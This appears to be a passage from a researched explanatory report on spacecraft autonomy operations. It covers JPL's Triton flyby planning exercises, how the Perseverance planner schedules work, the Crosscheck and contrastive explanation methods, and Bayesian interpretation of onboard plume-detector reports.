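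Bhamidipati and colleagues tested the method on a simulated hour with ten tasks and made 150 predictions from it by adding biases and noise. On a scale where 1 is a close match, a run meant to resemble the predictions averaged 0.78 for its tasks and 0.85 for its spacecraft states. A deliberately different run scored about 0.001 and 0.13. The method clearly separated the two runs, but both were simulations standing in for real flights. The researchers acknowledge that they assume the predictions adequately represent the possible paths, and that modeling the uncertainties exhaustively is still a research problem. When a real flight scores badly, the fault may lie in the spacecraft or in the model, and the score doesn't show which.

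### Six people plan a flyby of Triton

Castano and colleagues tried out their design with six people in a three-day exercise based on the Triton mapping scenario. Two, an investigation scientist and an autonomy engineer, came from the research team and already knew the scenario. The other four worked on JPL flight projects as a scientist, an instrument engineer, a mission planner and a data management engineer.

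The tools were click-through prototypes, which are screens with prepared contents and no working software behind them. A facilitator operated them at the participants' request, which led people to say aloud what they wanted to see and why. The researchers transcribed these discussions, collected written answers from each day and sorted the observations into themes.

On the first day, telemetry from the previous flyby showed an unexpected plume. Observing it again would conflict with the existing plan, and it might be gone by then, so the participants wrote a goal to photograph it only if the onboard detector found it still active. On the second day, they examined detailed predictions covering 10,000 simulated outcomes and approved the uplink. On the third day, they learned that the spacecraft had found and photographed the plume. But the researchers had also written a camera reset into the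 scenario, which left the spacecraft with only the less important of the features in the original plan. The participants had to work out why it had captured that feature instead of the higher-priority one.

They generally managed their tasks with the tools. Most of what the researchers learned, though, came from the arguments about the plan.

The participants first assumed that the spacecraft could not make all three of the observations they wanted, and debated which to favor. The detailed predictions then showed that it made all three in about 200 of the 10,000 cases, or 2 percent. That outcome would have satisfied everyone, and one scientist remarked that a real team might have spent a month on "arguments and drama for nothing". A preview of only the most likely case would not show such an outcome, however good its models are. Castano and colleagues concluded that teams should see more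 of the simulations earlier, partly so that they can look for ways to make a favorable outcome more likely. That seems right, although a team that sees such an outcome early may also hold out for it despite the low odds.

In the other dispute, one scientist made room for a new observation that depended on the onboard software, and the likelihood of that scientist's own observation fell from almost 100 percent to 70. The scientist felt that the change had compromised it. The group then discussed compromises, including ways to relax the plan without using autonomy. A conventional plan would have either included the observation or left it out. Here the scientist could see a 30 percent risk of losing the observation and knew whose goal had caused it, so the prediction made a conflict over goals visible before the flyby. It also gave the group a reason to take some discretion away from the spacecraft.

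Some scientists called the percentages somewhat arbitrary, objecting that they came from models of places people know very little about. The mission planner replied, "Such is planning". The autonomy engineer thought the models would improve as the mission went on, which is plausible for a tour with many flybys but would not help with the first one.

The autonomy engineer also noticed that the team had stopped arguing about which observations to include and started ranking them. The spacecraft would almost certainly make the observations at the top of the list and skip those at the bottom, but nobody could be sure where the cutoff would fall until it had flown.

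Participants mostly read the plan as a timeline and paid less attention to the task network diagram. The autonomy engineer did nearly all of the analysis with the timeline, the resource plots and the warning messages. A task network may be the right form for the planner but not the easiest for people to read, at least when the plan is simple.

### How much six people can show

An exercise like this is likely to reveal common problems but can easily miss rarer ones. If half of all operators would stumble over a certain screen, the chance that at least one of the four outside participants does so is 1 − 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 94 percent. For a problem that affects one operator in ten, the chance is only 34 percent. The complaint about late predictions is therefore worth acting on, but the lack of other complaints is weak evidence that there are no other problems.

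The study cannot show that the tools improve decisions. It had no comparison group working with conventional tools, and a facilitator who knew the software operated it for the participants. The screens were prepared in advance, so the predictions were never tested against a real spacecraft. The researchers added the camera reset to study trust, but their published findings do not report measuring trust before and after it. The reactions to the 2 percent and 70 percent figures are best read as two well-observed incidents.

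In a later, larger JPL exercise, eight scientists and operators analyzed two simulated flybys of Triton, with competing goals, several faults, and scheduling decisions that the researchers had made hard to guess (*Operations for Autonomy*, 2022). On the planning side, JPL reports two full cycles of uplink and downlink. According to both accounts, the tools supported the necessary work and helped users gain trust in the autonomy. In *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (2023), Castano, Rossi and colleagues conclude that the multi-flyby simulation "largely validated" the design, because operators could command the spacecraft effectively and interpret its decisions confidently.

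This is better evidence than the first study because the participants had to investigate anomalies and use what they learned in another plan. But the operators' confidence doesn't show that they were right, and none of these accounts includes data on how often their interpretations were correct or whether they trusted the planner less when it was less trustworthy. The exercises therefore support the claim that operators can work this way, but don't test whether they rely on the planner appropriately.

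### Intent that forms in conversation

All of these tools rely on people being able to say what they want if the software prompts them in the right way. But a study of Mars rover teams suggests that people work out what they want while they are planning.

Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten people who worked on the Curiosity rover, six of whom had also worked on Perseverance, for about ten hours in all. Scientists start with rough estimates of what the rover could observe and what resources it will have. Then new data arrive, engineers simulate the options, somebody finds that the plan uses too much power, and the scientists negotiate again. The scientists come to understand their own intent by comparing possible plans. By contrast, Chan and colleagues write, research on automated planning commonly assumes that people can formulate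 their intent perfectly in advance.

Go-betweens do much of this work. The researchers describe an "intent translator", who explains to engineers what the scientists want, and others who point out constraints, narrow down the options or propose compromises before an argument starts. The missions created official roles for this work months after operations began, when it became clear that they needed better coordination.

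Seven of the ten interviewees had coordination roles, so they would be expected to talk a lot about coordination. The finding that intent forms gradually is better supported, because it fits what happened in the Triton exercise. The scientist whose observation fell to 70 percent had agreed to the change and objected only after seeing the number. Besides testing the stated intent, the prediction helped the scientist discover a preference that no form would have elicited on the first day.

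If so, operators need time to go back and forth between goals and predictions, and some missions have much more time than others. Castano, Rossi and colleagues note that Cassini's team began its final round of planning about 20 weeks before the spacecraft carried out the plan. Curiosity's short-term planning covers only the next one to three Martian days. A team planning a flyby could simulate and debate its plan several times, while a rover team might have time to do so only once.

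Even the slower team can't discuss every combination of events, because ten events that may or may not happen give 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations. People have to agree on general rules and can then use simulation to find the few combinations in which the rules produce a result nobody wants.

*Mission Operations Planning for Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (2023) lists recommendations from the last year of JPL's project, starting with "Don't underestimate intent modeling". It also advises missions to train people on the autonomy early and to let them mix high-level tasks with fixed command sequences. A team could then keep exact control over an observation it doesn't want to leave to the planner. JPL's downlink researchers add that tools that require new models are hard to adopt, because building models is hard.

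JPL has also adopted the task network editor outside the Neptune study, for strategic planning on CADRE, a technology demonstration with a group of lunar rovers. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues, 2025) describes CADRE's planning and execution software. JPL reports that the editor drastically shortened modeling and let people who are not planning experts take part, but gives no figures. In 2023, Castano, Rossi and colleagues were still building the other tools into mission systems. They had concentrated on the planner, and operators would need further tools for event detection, the function that determines whether there is a plume to photograph.

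## How can a planner explain why it did, or did not do, something?

Simulations can show that the planner will probably leave out an observation, but to restore it, operators need to know why. If the planner follows explicit rules, software can find the exact reason by applying those rules again. Perseverance's planner, in regular use since October 2023, is a good example because its rules are simple enough to follow by hand.

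### How Perseverance's planner builds a schedule

Operators send the rover a list of activities. Each has a priority, an expected duration and a range of permitted start times. The list also gives the equipment, energy and data storage that each activity uses, the activities that have to finish before it, and any state the rover has to be in, such as having its drill stowed. Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*, describe how the planner turns this list into a schedule:

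1. Take the activity with the highest priority.
2. Find the times that satisfy its own constraints, given what is already in the schedule.
3. Within those times, look for a start that also leaves room for heating and for keeping the rover awake, without draining the battery too far.
4. If there is such a start, put the activity there. Otherwise, leave it out.
5. Go on to the next activity, without moving or removing anything already in the schedule.

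Heating and energy complicate the search. Perseverance's power source runs constantly, but whenever the computer is awake the rover uses more power than the source supplies, so the battery charges only while the rover sleeps. Motors and instruments must also be warm before use. Heating them takes longer and uses more energy early in the day, when it is colder, though activities that use the same part can share the heating. The energy an activity needs therefore depends on when it runs and what else runs around that time.

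Many planners backtrack, meaning they undo earlier choices when they get stuck. Perseverance's planner doesn't, because it has very little computing power. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) reports that the rover's processor runs at 133 megahertz and that about 90 software tasks share it. In its first year, the planner took an average of six seconds to produce a schedule without backtracking.

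The simple method sometimes misses a better schedule. Suppose activities A and B each need the arm for half an hour. A has the higher priority and can start at any time from 10:00 to 11:30, while B can start only at 10:00. If the planner puts A at 10:00, B no longer fits, although A could have waited. The planner doesn't look ahead to B when it places A, and it doesn't move A when B fails to fit. The operators could fit both in by giving B the higher priority.

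The CADRE lunar rovers schedule tasks in the same way. Rabideau and colleagues note that the task that produces the team plan must therefore have a higher priority than driving, because driving requires a team plan.

On Mars, activities rarely take exactly as long as scheduled. Perseverance's executive, like MEXEC, can delay or drop an activity when its time comes. It checks about once a second and can also start a later activity early if the rover is idle. After a larger surprise, such as an activity failing or ending much earlier or later than expected, the planner builds a new schedule from the rover's current condition.

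Operators can easily read too much into the planner's choices. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, warn that people who expect the rover to minimize heating or time awake may be surprised by how "dumb" it is. About nine times out of ten, an activity starts as early as its operators have allowed, even when that wastes energy. If somebody asks why an observation began at 10:00, the answer is usually that 10:00 was the first time that worked, even if "to save energy" sounds plausible.

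### Which activity closed the last opening?

JPL built Crosscheck to explain why an activity did not get into the schedule. It analyzes schedules from Copilot, which runs on the ground and uses the same core algorithm as the Mars 2020 rover. According to *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020), Crosscheck first finds the earliest point at which the activity no longer fits, then works out which constraints are responsible.

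Suppose that 32 activities have a higher priority than the one that failed. Crosscheck could add them one at a time and test after each whether the failed activity still fits. It uses a binary search instead, which halves the range of possibilities with every test:

- with the first 16 activities in the schedule, the failed activity still fits;
- with the first 24, it doesn't;
- with the first 20, it fits;
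- with the first 22, it doesn't;
- with the first 21, it fits.

The 22nd activity therefore closed the last opening. Crosscheck found this in five runs of the scheduler, and it generally needs about log₂ *N* runs for *N* activities.

The search works because nothing moves once it is in the schedule. Adding activities normally only removes openings, so an activity that fails once will keep failing. The exception is an activity that depends on another one. If a measurement needs the drill stowed, and the 18th activity stows it, the measurement would fail the test with only the first 16 activities, even if the schedule had plenty of room. To avoid this, Crosscheck ignores the requirement until the test includes every higher-priority activity that could satisfy it.

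The 21 activities ranked before the 22nd may also have taken openings the failed activity could have used, so the user can try changing any of the 22. Changing only those ranked 23 to 32 wouldn't help, because the failed activity had already run out of openings before the planner reached them. If a change does free an opening, one of those ten may take it, so the user has to look at Crosscheck again.

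### Which constraints cannot hold together?

For each kind of constraint, Crosscheck has a list of valid intervals, which are periods when the constraint holds for long enough to complete the activity. It checks each kind by itself, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on, until it finds a combination with no valid interval in common. This combination is a smallest set of constraints that can't hold together, and there may be several of the same size.

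Take a 30-minute activity with three constraints:

| Constraint | When it holds |
|---|---|
| Permitted time | 10:00–12:00 |
| Arm is free | 10:00–10:30 and 13:00–14:00 |
| Rover is in the required state | 11:00–11:30 and 13:00–14:00 |

Each constraint leaves enough time by itself, and so does every pair:

- the permitted time and the arm leave 10:00–10:30;
- the permitted time and the rover state leave 11:00–11:30;
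- the arm and the rover state leave 13:00–14:00.

All three together leave no time, so the explanation has to include all three. If it included only the arm and the permitted time, an operator could look at 10:00 and see that the arm was free then.

A complete explanation also shows the operator more ways to solve the problem. Any two of the three constraints leave room for the activity, so relaxing the third can be enough. The operator could let the activity run until 13:30, free the arm at 11:00, or get the rover into the required state by 10:00. The intervals matter too, because freeing the arm at 11:30 would not help.

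This method can be slow in principle. A set of *n* constraints has 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 combinations, so three constraints have seven and thirty have more than a billion. In the worst case, as in the example, only the full set fails, and Crosscheck has to check every combination. It also recomputes intersections instead of saving them, so Agrawal and colleagues give its worst-case running time as O(*n*2<sup>*n*</sup>), meaning it can grow in proportion to *n* times 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

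In practice, checking combinations of constraints takes little computation. Crosscheck first merges constraints of the same kind, and Agrawal and colleagues list only seven kinds. In realistic plans, they never found a conflict that needed more than three kinds to explain. That leaves 7 single kinds, 21 pairs and 35 groups of three, or at most 63 combinations to check. The researchers mention a more efficient published algorithm, but this step wasn't slowing Crosscheck down.

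### From a conflict to a change in the plan

An activity can pass all of these checks and still fail because of energy, peak power, heating or sleep. Crosscheck then shows which limit ruled out each start time the scheduler considered.

When the battery is too low, often no single activity is the cause. Crosscheck therefore lists everything that has used energy up to a chosen time, with the largest user first. In one example from the paper, heating for the drive used about 836,000 watt-seconds, while keeping the rover awake used about 11,000. A planner would save more energy by moving the drive to a warmer hour than by shortening the time awake. When the paper was written, the list could also include activities from before the battery was last full, which had no effect on its current charge.

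The user still has to decide what to change. In another of the paper's examples, an activity had to run at the same time as a radio pass, but its permitted start times didn't overlap enough with a pass. Science planners probably couldn't drop that requirement, so the practical solution was to widen the range of start times. A different activity failed because it needed the drill stowed and nothing earlier in the plan stowed it, so the planners would have to add an activity to stow it. Crosscheck identified the constraints in both cases, but explicit suggestions such as "extend the window to 13:30" were still future work in 2020.

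During development, JPL held weekly sessions in which science planners created plans and used Crosscheck to diagnose the failures. Agrawal and colleagues report that the feedback was positive and that users could usually tell what to change just by reading the short failure notes. Some terms, such as "valid intervals", were unfamiliar to people without a scheduling background. Users also had to know that the scheduler works in priority order to understand everything on the screen, and the developers expected new users to need in-depth training.

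The paper doesn't give the number of users or their success rate, or compare them with people working without Crosscheck. Still, a user can quickly test an explanation by changing the constraint and running Copilot again. Operators were using Crosscheck in 2022, and *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) still includes it among the mission's ground tools.

### When the planner compares whole schedules

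Other planners are optimizers, which compare possible schedules and choose the one with the best score. An optimizer may reject a request because no schedule can include it, or because including it would lower the score. In *Why Not?*, Khan (2026) considers satellites that photograph Earth and proposes a different explanation for each case. If the request is impossible, the explanation is a minimal set of conflicting constraints. If it is possible but would lower the score, the explanation lists the requests it would displace and how much the score would fall.

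A took B's place at 10:00 because Perseverance's planner considered A first. The planner does not compare a schedule with A alone to one with both to see which is better. An explanation that works for an optimizer could therefore be false for this planner, even if both produced the same schedule.

To find a minimal conflict, Khan requires the rejected request to be in the schedule and then removes the other constraints one at a time. If removing a constraint makes the schedule possible, that constraint is part of the conflict and goes back in; otherwise it stays out. For the 30-minute activity, removing any of the three constraints makes room, so all three go back in. With *n* constraints, this takes at most *n* checks instead of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. But each check can be a large scheduling problem, and the method finds only one minimal conflict even if there are several.

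Khan tested this on ten image requests, three satellites and one ground station in Svalbard. Two of the satellites never came within reach of the station. The third did, but it had only 1.6 gigabytes of free storage, and each image needed 1.8. Seven of the requests were impossible. Khan compared the explanations with those from a "post-hoc" method, which inspects the finished schedule without access to the optimizer's constraints.

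For two requests, the post-hoc method listed both a missing ground contact and a lack of storage as causes, although the lack of storage alone ruled them out. An operator might have paid for an extra contact that made no difference. Another three requests could have used either type of satellite, so they failed only because both options were unavailable. For these, the post-hoc method listed the missing contact but not the lack of storage. Arranging a contact would have worked, but the operator would not have learned that freeing 0.2 gigabytes would also have worked, probably at lower cost.

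Khan used the constraint-based explanations as the correct answers when scoring the post-hoc method, so this comparison could not show them to be wrong. Making the changes they identified was a better test, and all seven requests then became possible. But Khan built this one case to include joint causes, and no operators took part, so the case shows how post-hoc explanations can fail, not how often they do. The method also slows down as the problem grows. It took less than half a second to explain the seven rejections, but 14 minutes in a test with 200 requests.

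### Why C instead of B?

People often want less than a complete list of reasons. Someone who asks why a rover went to waypoint C may have expected it to go to B, and may want to know why it went to C instead. Researchers call this a contrastive question, and the alternative that didn't happen the foil.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) uses the example of a rover inspecting a nuclear waste store, whose operator asks why it chose C instead of B. The paper proposes a belief-desire-intention agent, a program that keeps explicit records of what it takes to be true, its long-term goals and the goals it is currently pursuing. On the way to B, the rover's sensors indicate an obstacle. The agent adds this to its beliefs, and a rule against collisions leads it to choose C. The answer can come directly from this record: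 there appeared to be an obstacle on the way to B, and the rover must not hit obstacles.

The agent could also answer questions about things it hasn't done. If a safety inspector asks why the rover can't go to waypoint X, the agent would simulate the instruction without moving and report the condition that blocks it, such as X being too close to a drum of waste. This would let the inspector test safety rules without risk. The paper describes a design and leaves building it to future work.

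Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives exact rules for choosing what to include. The agent's options form a tree, with its main goal at the top, different ways of achieving it below and individual actions at the bottom. A full explanation of an action contains

- the goals that the action served;
- the conditions that made it possible or ruled out alternatives;
- the agent's preferences among the options that were left.

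In Winikoff's example, an agent gets coffee from a staff kitchen and begins by fetching its own staff card. The full explanation has six parts, including that the agent wanted kitchen coffee and that a colleague with another coffee machine was out. If someone asks why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing one, the explanation includes only that it had a card and that it preferred to use its own. The other four parts are left out because they would have been the same with a borrowed card.

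Winikoff used 1,000 randomly generated trees to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. Once the full explanation had more than ten parts, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed about the same, however long the full one became.

If a planner keeps no record of beliefs and goals, software can still answer a contrastive question, such as "Why did you go to C rather than B?", by planning again. In *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar (2025) adds the user's alternative to the problem, produces a second plan and compares it with the original. The operator might learn that going to B would have taken longer. This helps the operator decide what to do next, but it doesn't show why the planner chose C. Perseverance's planner may never have considered B.

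The second plan may also not exist. Some problems combine separate actions with quantities that change continuously, such as battery charge. No algorithm can determine in every case whether such a problem has a plan, so when a planner finds none, it may be unclear whether the task is impossible. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025), by Sarwar and Ray, describes a way to look for places that any successful plan for these problems would have to visit. In one example, a rover that has to collect soil and rock must pass through seven places in a fixed order. These places divide the task into smaller ones, which makes it easier to find the part that can't be done.

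### A study in which explanations did not always help

Winikoff also tested the explanations on people recruited online, who read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations of the machine's actions, another received contrastive ones, and the third received none. At the end, everyone saw both types of explanation and chose between them. Of 161 responses, Winikoff excluded 30 for failed attention checks and 27 for inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104.

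| Measure | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
|---|---|
| Preference | Contrastive preferred in two scenarios, full in two, no significant preference in two |
| Perceived quality and level of detail | No significant difference |
| Trust in the machine | Higher for both machines |
| Feeling of understanding | Higher in one of six scenarios |
| Belief that the machine acted correctly | Higher in two of six scenarios |

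On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. The result for understanding is much weaker. If explanations made no difference, six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce at least one positive result about 26 percent of the time.

Neither type of explanation significantly increased trust compared with giving no explanation. In two scenarios, people who received a full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who received none. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations can reduce trust and confidence.

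A contrastive explanation can also answer the wrong question. In one scenario, the robot explained that it had flipped a pancake with a spatula "because I have a spatula". This explanation was based on the assumption that people would wonder why the robot didn't toss the pancake, so it left out that the first side was ready. People preferred the full explanation. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative, which would be easy in a control room.

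A mistake in an explanation may be a simpler cause of some of the drone results. In two scenarios, someone had asked the drone to deliver supplies, but the full explanation printed in the paper's appendix mentions a task to guide a first responder. If participants noticed, it could have lowered their trust in the drone. The mistake can't account for the result with the pancake robot.

The machines acted correctly in every scenario, so more trust was always better. The study measured how people felt about the machines, and it is good evidence that explanations don't automatically make people more confident. It did not test whether people could catch a mistake, so it doesn't show whether explanations help them judge when to rely on a machine.

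### Exact about the model, possibly wrong about Mars

Crosscheck, Khan's method and Winikoff's rules can all identify exactly which constraints, beliefs or preferences led to a result. But they take the planner's information about the world as given, and it may be wrong.

For Perseverance, Connell and colleagues list several differences between the ground simulation and the rover. The simulation has to use predictions of temperature and battery charge. It also replans at different times, because activities don't last exactly as long as expected. The predictions tend to be cautious. Agrawal and colleagues cite data showing that the Curiosity rover's activities took 28 percent less time than predicted on average. Hazelrig and colleagues found that Perseverance often had enough energy for optional activities when the ground model predicted that it wouldn't. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025)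 reports an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, in which 96 percent of the optional activities ran successfully.

Suppose that in the 30-minute example, another activity is forecast to occupy the arm from 10:30 to 13:00 but finishes at 11:00. The arm is then free while the rover is in the required state, so the rejected activity fits. Crosscheck's explanation matched the forecast, but the conflict never happened on Mars. If the operators had deleted the rejected activity because of the explanation, they would have lost it unnecessarily, since the rover could have scheduled it when replanning if it had still been in the plan.

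The forecast can also be too optimistic. An activity may fit into the ground schedule and then fail on Mars because the morning is colder than expected. To explain this, operators need the rover's actual temperatures and battery charge. Connell and colleagues describe tools that use telemetry to reconstruct the schedule as it ran. The planner itself may also have a fault. Gaines reports that during the first year, flight software helped keep one activity from being scheduled, and a list of conflicting constraints might not reveal that.

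Some explanations are meant to bring a person's understanding into line with the planner's. Sarwar describes "model reconciliation", in which software compares the two and shows the user differences that explain the result. This helps an operator who doesn't know that a road is closed. But if the road is open and the planner's map is out of date, the same explanation would mislead the operator.

The rover in the waste store could be wrong in a similar way. If its sensors mistook a shadow for an obstacle, "there appeared to be an obstacle" would still be a faithful explanation of why it went to C. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest including an image of the supposed obstacle, so that the operator can see whether anything was there.

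## What does a report of a detection, or of nothing detected, tell the operator?

A spacecraft near Neptune can't send every image its detector examines, so Castano and colleagues ask how an operator should interpret a "negative detection", a report that the software looked for a plume and found none. The operator gets the same report whether there was no plume or the detector missed one, which could happen because its threshold was too high or because the gain of the camera's sensor (how strongly it amplifies the signal) was wrong.

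Operators can still estimate how likely each explanation is, but they need to know how often plumes occur and how often the detector makes each kind of mistake. Reports from more than one pass also help.

### Reading a single report

Before a report arrives, the operator has some idea of how likely a plume is. This is the prior probability, *p*. The detection rate, *D*, is the share of real plumes that the detector reports. The false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of plume-free passes on which it reports a plume anyway. Bayes' rule combines the three:

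- P(plume | positive report) = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)
- P(plume | negative report) = *p*(1 − *D*) / (*p*(1 − *D*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plume is present on 20 percent of passes, independently each time. The detector finds 90 percent of plumes and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the passes without one. A thousand passes would then turn out roughly like this:

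| | Plume reported | No plume reported |
|---|---|---|
| Plume present (200 passes) | 180 | 20 |
| No plume (800 passes) | 40 | 760 |

Of the 220 positive reports, 180 are right, so a plume is about 82 percent likely after a positive report. Of the 780 negative reports, 20 are wrong, so a plume is about 2.6 percent likely after a negative report. The detector is wrong in 18 percent of its positive reports, even though it gives a false alarm on only 5 percent of passes without a plume, because those passes are four times as common as passes with one.

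### How common are plumes?

Often nobody knows the prior, as with water plumes on Jupiter's moon Europa. Roth, Leonard and colleagues (2025) review the evidence in *Plume Activity on Europa*. In 2012 the Hubble Space Telescope recorded extra light from hydrogen and oxygen that would fit a cloud of water vapor, but two earlier observations and several later ones did not show it. Other Hubble images had dark anomalies at the moon's edge, which could be plumes or the result of a slight misalignment. The Keck telescope detected water vapor in one of 17 observations. The James Webb Space Telescope found none, and its upper limit is below the amounts in the published detections, but it had observed only one side of Europa for about ten minutes. Roth and colleagues conclude from spacecraft images that plume activity is neither widespread nor large, and may be sporadic.

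A positive report from the invented detector multiplies the odds of a plume by *D*/*F*, or 18. An operator who took Keck's one in 17 as the prior would then think a plume 53 percent likely, while one who started from 1 percent would think it 15 percent likely. Both would be reasoning correctly, and the literature on Europa doesn't settle which prior is better.

### What "no plume" can include

The detection rate and false alarm rate come from tests. *Enabling Onboard Detection of Events of Scientific Interest for the Europa Clipper* (Wagstaff, Doran and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype plume detector for a NASA spacecraft due to reach Jupiter in 2030. The detector fits a circle to Europa's edge, then searches a ring from 101 to 120 percent of the moon's radius. It divides the ring into 1,024 sectors and reports a plume if any sector is much brighter than usual for that image.

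Researchers tested the prototype plume detector on 308 images that earlier missions took of Europa and other bodies. Raising the detector's threshold for reporting a plume reduces false alarms but also misses more plumes, so engineers plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold and measure the area under the curve. The prototype scored 0.77, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

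No threshold could therefore have given it the invented detector's 90 percent detection rate and 5 percent false alarm rate on those images. The curve never falls as the false alarm rate rises, so a detector that reaches 90 percent detection at 5 percent false alarms has an area under its curve of at least 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. Newer methods may well do better, but Clipper's processor runs at 200 megahertz at most, which Wagstaff and colleagues considered too slow for deep neural networks.

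When the prototype failed to find the moon's edge, the result was counted as "no plume". That is reasonable for deciding which images to send first, but an operator would want to know whether the software had found nothing or had been unable to search. Suppose the edge-finding step fails on 10 percent of passes, whether or not there is a plume. After a failure, the probability of a plume is still 20 percent. After a completed search that finds nothing, it is 2.6 percent. If the spacecraft sends "no plume" in both cases, the operator can conclude only that the probability is about 4.7 percent. Adding one bit to the message would let the operator distinguish the two cases.

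A completed search that finds nothing also rules out only what the detector could detect. For hot spots on Europa's surface, Wagstaff and colleagues tried a threshold of 140 kelvin, high enough to prevent false alarms in their simulated data. A reported detection would then be almost conclusive. But a warm area that filled only a small part of a pixel might not reach the threshold, so a negative report would mean only that there was no hot spot above a certain size and temperature.

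### Ten negative reports in a row

Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the plume detector's threshold is wrong, so that it catches only 10 percent of plumes and never raises a false alarm. A working detector reports nothing on 78 percent of passes, and this faulty one reports nothing on 98 percent. Each negative report therefore multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.98/0.78, or about 1.26. After *n* negative reports in a row, the odds are

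(5/95) × (0.98/0.78)<sup>*n*</sup>.

One negative report raises the probability of a fault only from 5 to about 6 percent. Ten raise it to about 34 percent, and twenty to 83.5 percent.

As the operator's suspicion of a fault grows, each negative report becomes weaker evidence that no plume was present. After a single negative report, the probability that the detector missed a plume on that pass is about 3.5 percent. After twenty in a row, the probability that it missed one on the latest pass is 16 percent, not much below the 20 percent the operator started with. Under these assumptions, twenty negative reports in a row are mainly evidence that the detector is faulty rather than that plumes are absent.

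A positive report is strong evidence against a fault. A working detector reports a plume on 22 percent of passes and a faulty one on 2 percent, so a positive report divides the odds of a fault by 11. If it came after ten negatives, the probability of a fault would drop from 34 percent to about 4.5 percent.

### If plumes last

The calculation so far assumes that a plume on one pass doesn't change the chance of one on the next. If plumes last for months, a moon without one on this pass will probably have none on the next, and even a perfect detector will report nothing many times in a row. A run of negatives is then much weaker evidence of a fault.

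| How plumes behave (present on 20% of passes overall) | Probability of a fault after 10 negatives | After 20 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Independent on every pass | 34% | 83.5% |
| A plume has an 80% chance of still being there on the next pass | 13% | 25% |
| Present on every pass or on none | 9% | 13% |

An operator who wrongly assumed that successive negatives were independent could spend weeks hunting for a fault in a working detector. So the team needs some idea of how long plumes last before it can use a run of negatives to diagnose the detector.

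Dependence also weakens positive reports. If two reports from the same pass have independent errors, the second raises the probability of a plume from 82 to almost 99 percent. But if the same patch of bright ice set off the detector both times, the second report adds nothing. *Adaptive Science Operations in Deep Space Missions Using Offline Belief State Planning* (2025) addresses a related problem for a lander that would test plume samples from Saturn's moon Enceladus for signs of life. Several sensors may pick up the same underlying process, so the paper uses a Bayesian network, a graph that records which quantities directly influence which others, to keep the software from counting related measurements as separate confirmations.

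### Many unknowns at once

On a real mission, operators are uncertain about much more than a plume and a threshold. JPL's inference tool deals with this by using a factor graph, which expresses the joint probability of many unknowns as a product of factors that each involve only a few of them. For the plume example, the product is

P(θ) × ∏<sub>*t*</sub> P(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>) × P(*r*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*<sub>*t*</sub>, θ).

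Here θ is the state of the threshold (right or wrong), *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is whether there is a plume on pass *t*, and *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the detector's report. The middle factor is the prior on the first pass, and on later passes it describes how long plumes last. The rows of the table differ only in this factor. Engineers can add factors for the camera's direction or the sensor's gain without rewriting the rest.

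In JPL's version, one chain of variables represents the plume's existence over time and a parallel chain represents its absence. Both connect to the detector's threshold. The graph also includes the possibility that the spacecraft never correctly applied the threshold operators commanded. Maximizing a product is the same as minimizing the sum of its factors' negative logarithms, so the software can treat each factor as an error and look for the combination of hypotheses with the smallest total error.

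The tool can also set a measurement aside. Castano and colleagues give the example of a magnetometer reading that jumps far more than noise could explain, although under their model the magnetic field should change gradually. The tool solves the problem once with the reading and once with the reading "detached", then compares the errors. It treats a broken sensor as one hypothesis among others and keeps the reading in case another hypothesis fits better.

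Operators need more than the most likely explanation. After ten negatives with independent plumes, there is still a 66 percent chance that the detector works, but a one-in-three chance of a fault is enough to justify investigating. The tool therefore also produces a probability distribution for each unknown. In 2021, Castano and colleagues had not yet connected these results to the operators' screens, and they give no figures for how often the tool finds the right explanation.

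It also depends on a model of the onboard planner, which is easiest to build when the planner explicitly optimizes for the operators' goals. If the planner relies on rules of thumb that are hard to relate to those goals, the tool can run a copy of the flight code instead, which is more exact but harder for people to interpret.

### Matching telemetry to a group of predictions

The simulations a team runs before a flyby provide another set of hypotheses. In the earlier mapping example, each of the 10,000 runs produced either a complete map or plume pictures with four or five map strips. After a complete map, the battery ended at 46 or 43 percent, depending on how much power each strip used. It ended at 42 percent after plume pictures and four strips, and at 40 percent after plume pictures and five.

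Suppose the first measurement to reach Earth is a battery level of 42.5 percent, accurate within one point. Two groups of runs fit this level: 3,500 that produced a complete map with high power use, and 1,500 that produced the plume pictures with four strips. If both groups fit equally well, the complete map is 70 percent likely. If an event record of a plume detection then arrived, the plume pictures with four strips would become the better match.

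Castano and colleagues' analysis tool supports this kind of matching and can also list only the mismatches, including predicted event records that never arrived, which people easily overlook. In the Triton exercise, a spacecraft engineer pointed out that, before the planner's own log came down, stepping through the groups could suggest what the planner had chosen.

A good match is less reassuring if the telemetry comes from the estimate that operators are trying to check. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025) describes a basic level of autonomy in which the spacecraft reports its own assessment of its situation and operators use other telemetry to confirm it. That telemetry has to be independent of the assessment, as serious problems on two Japanese spacecraft show.

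### Hitomi and the rotation that wasn't there

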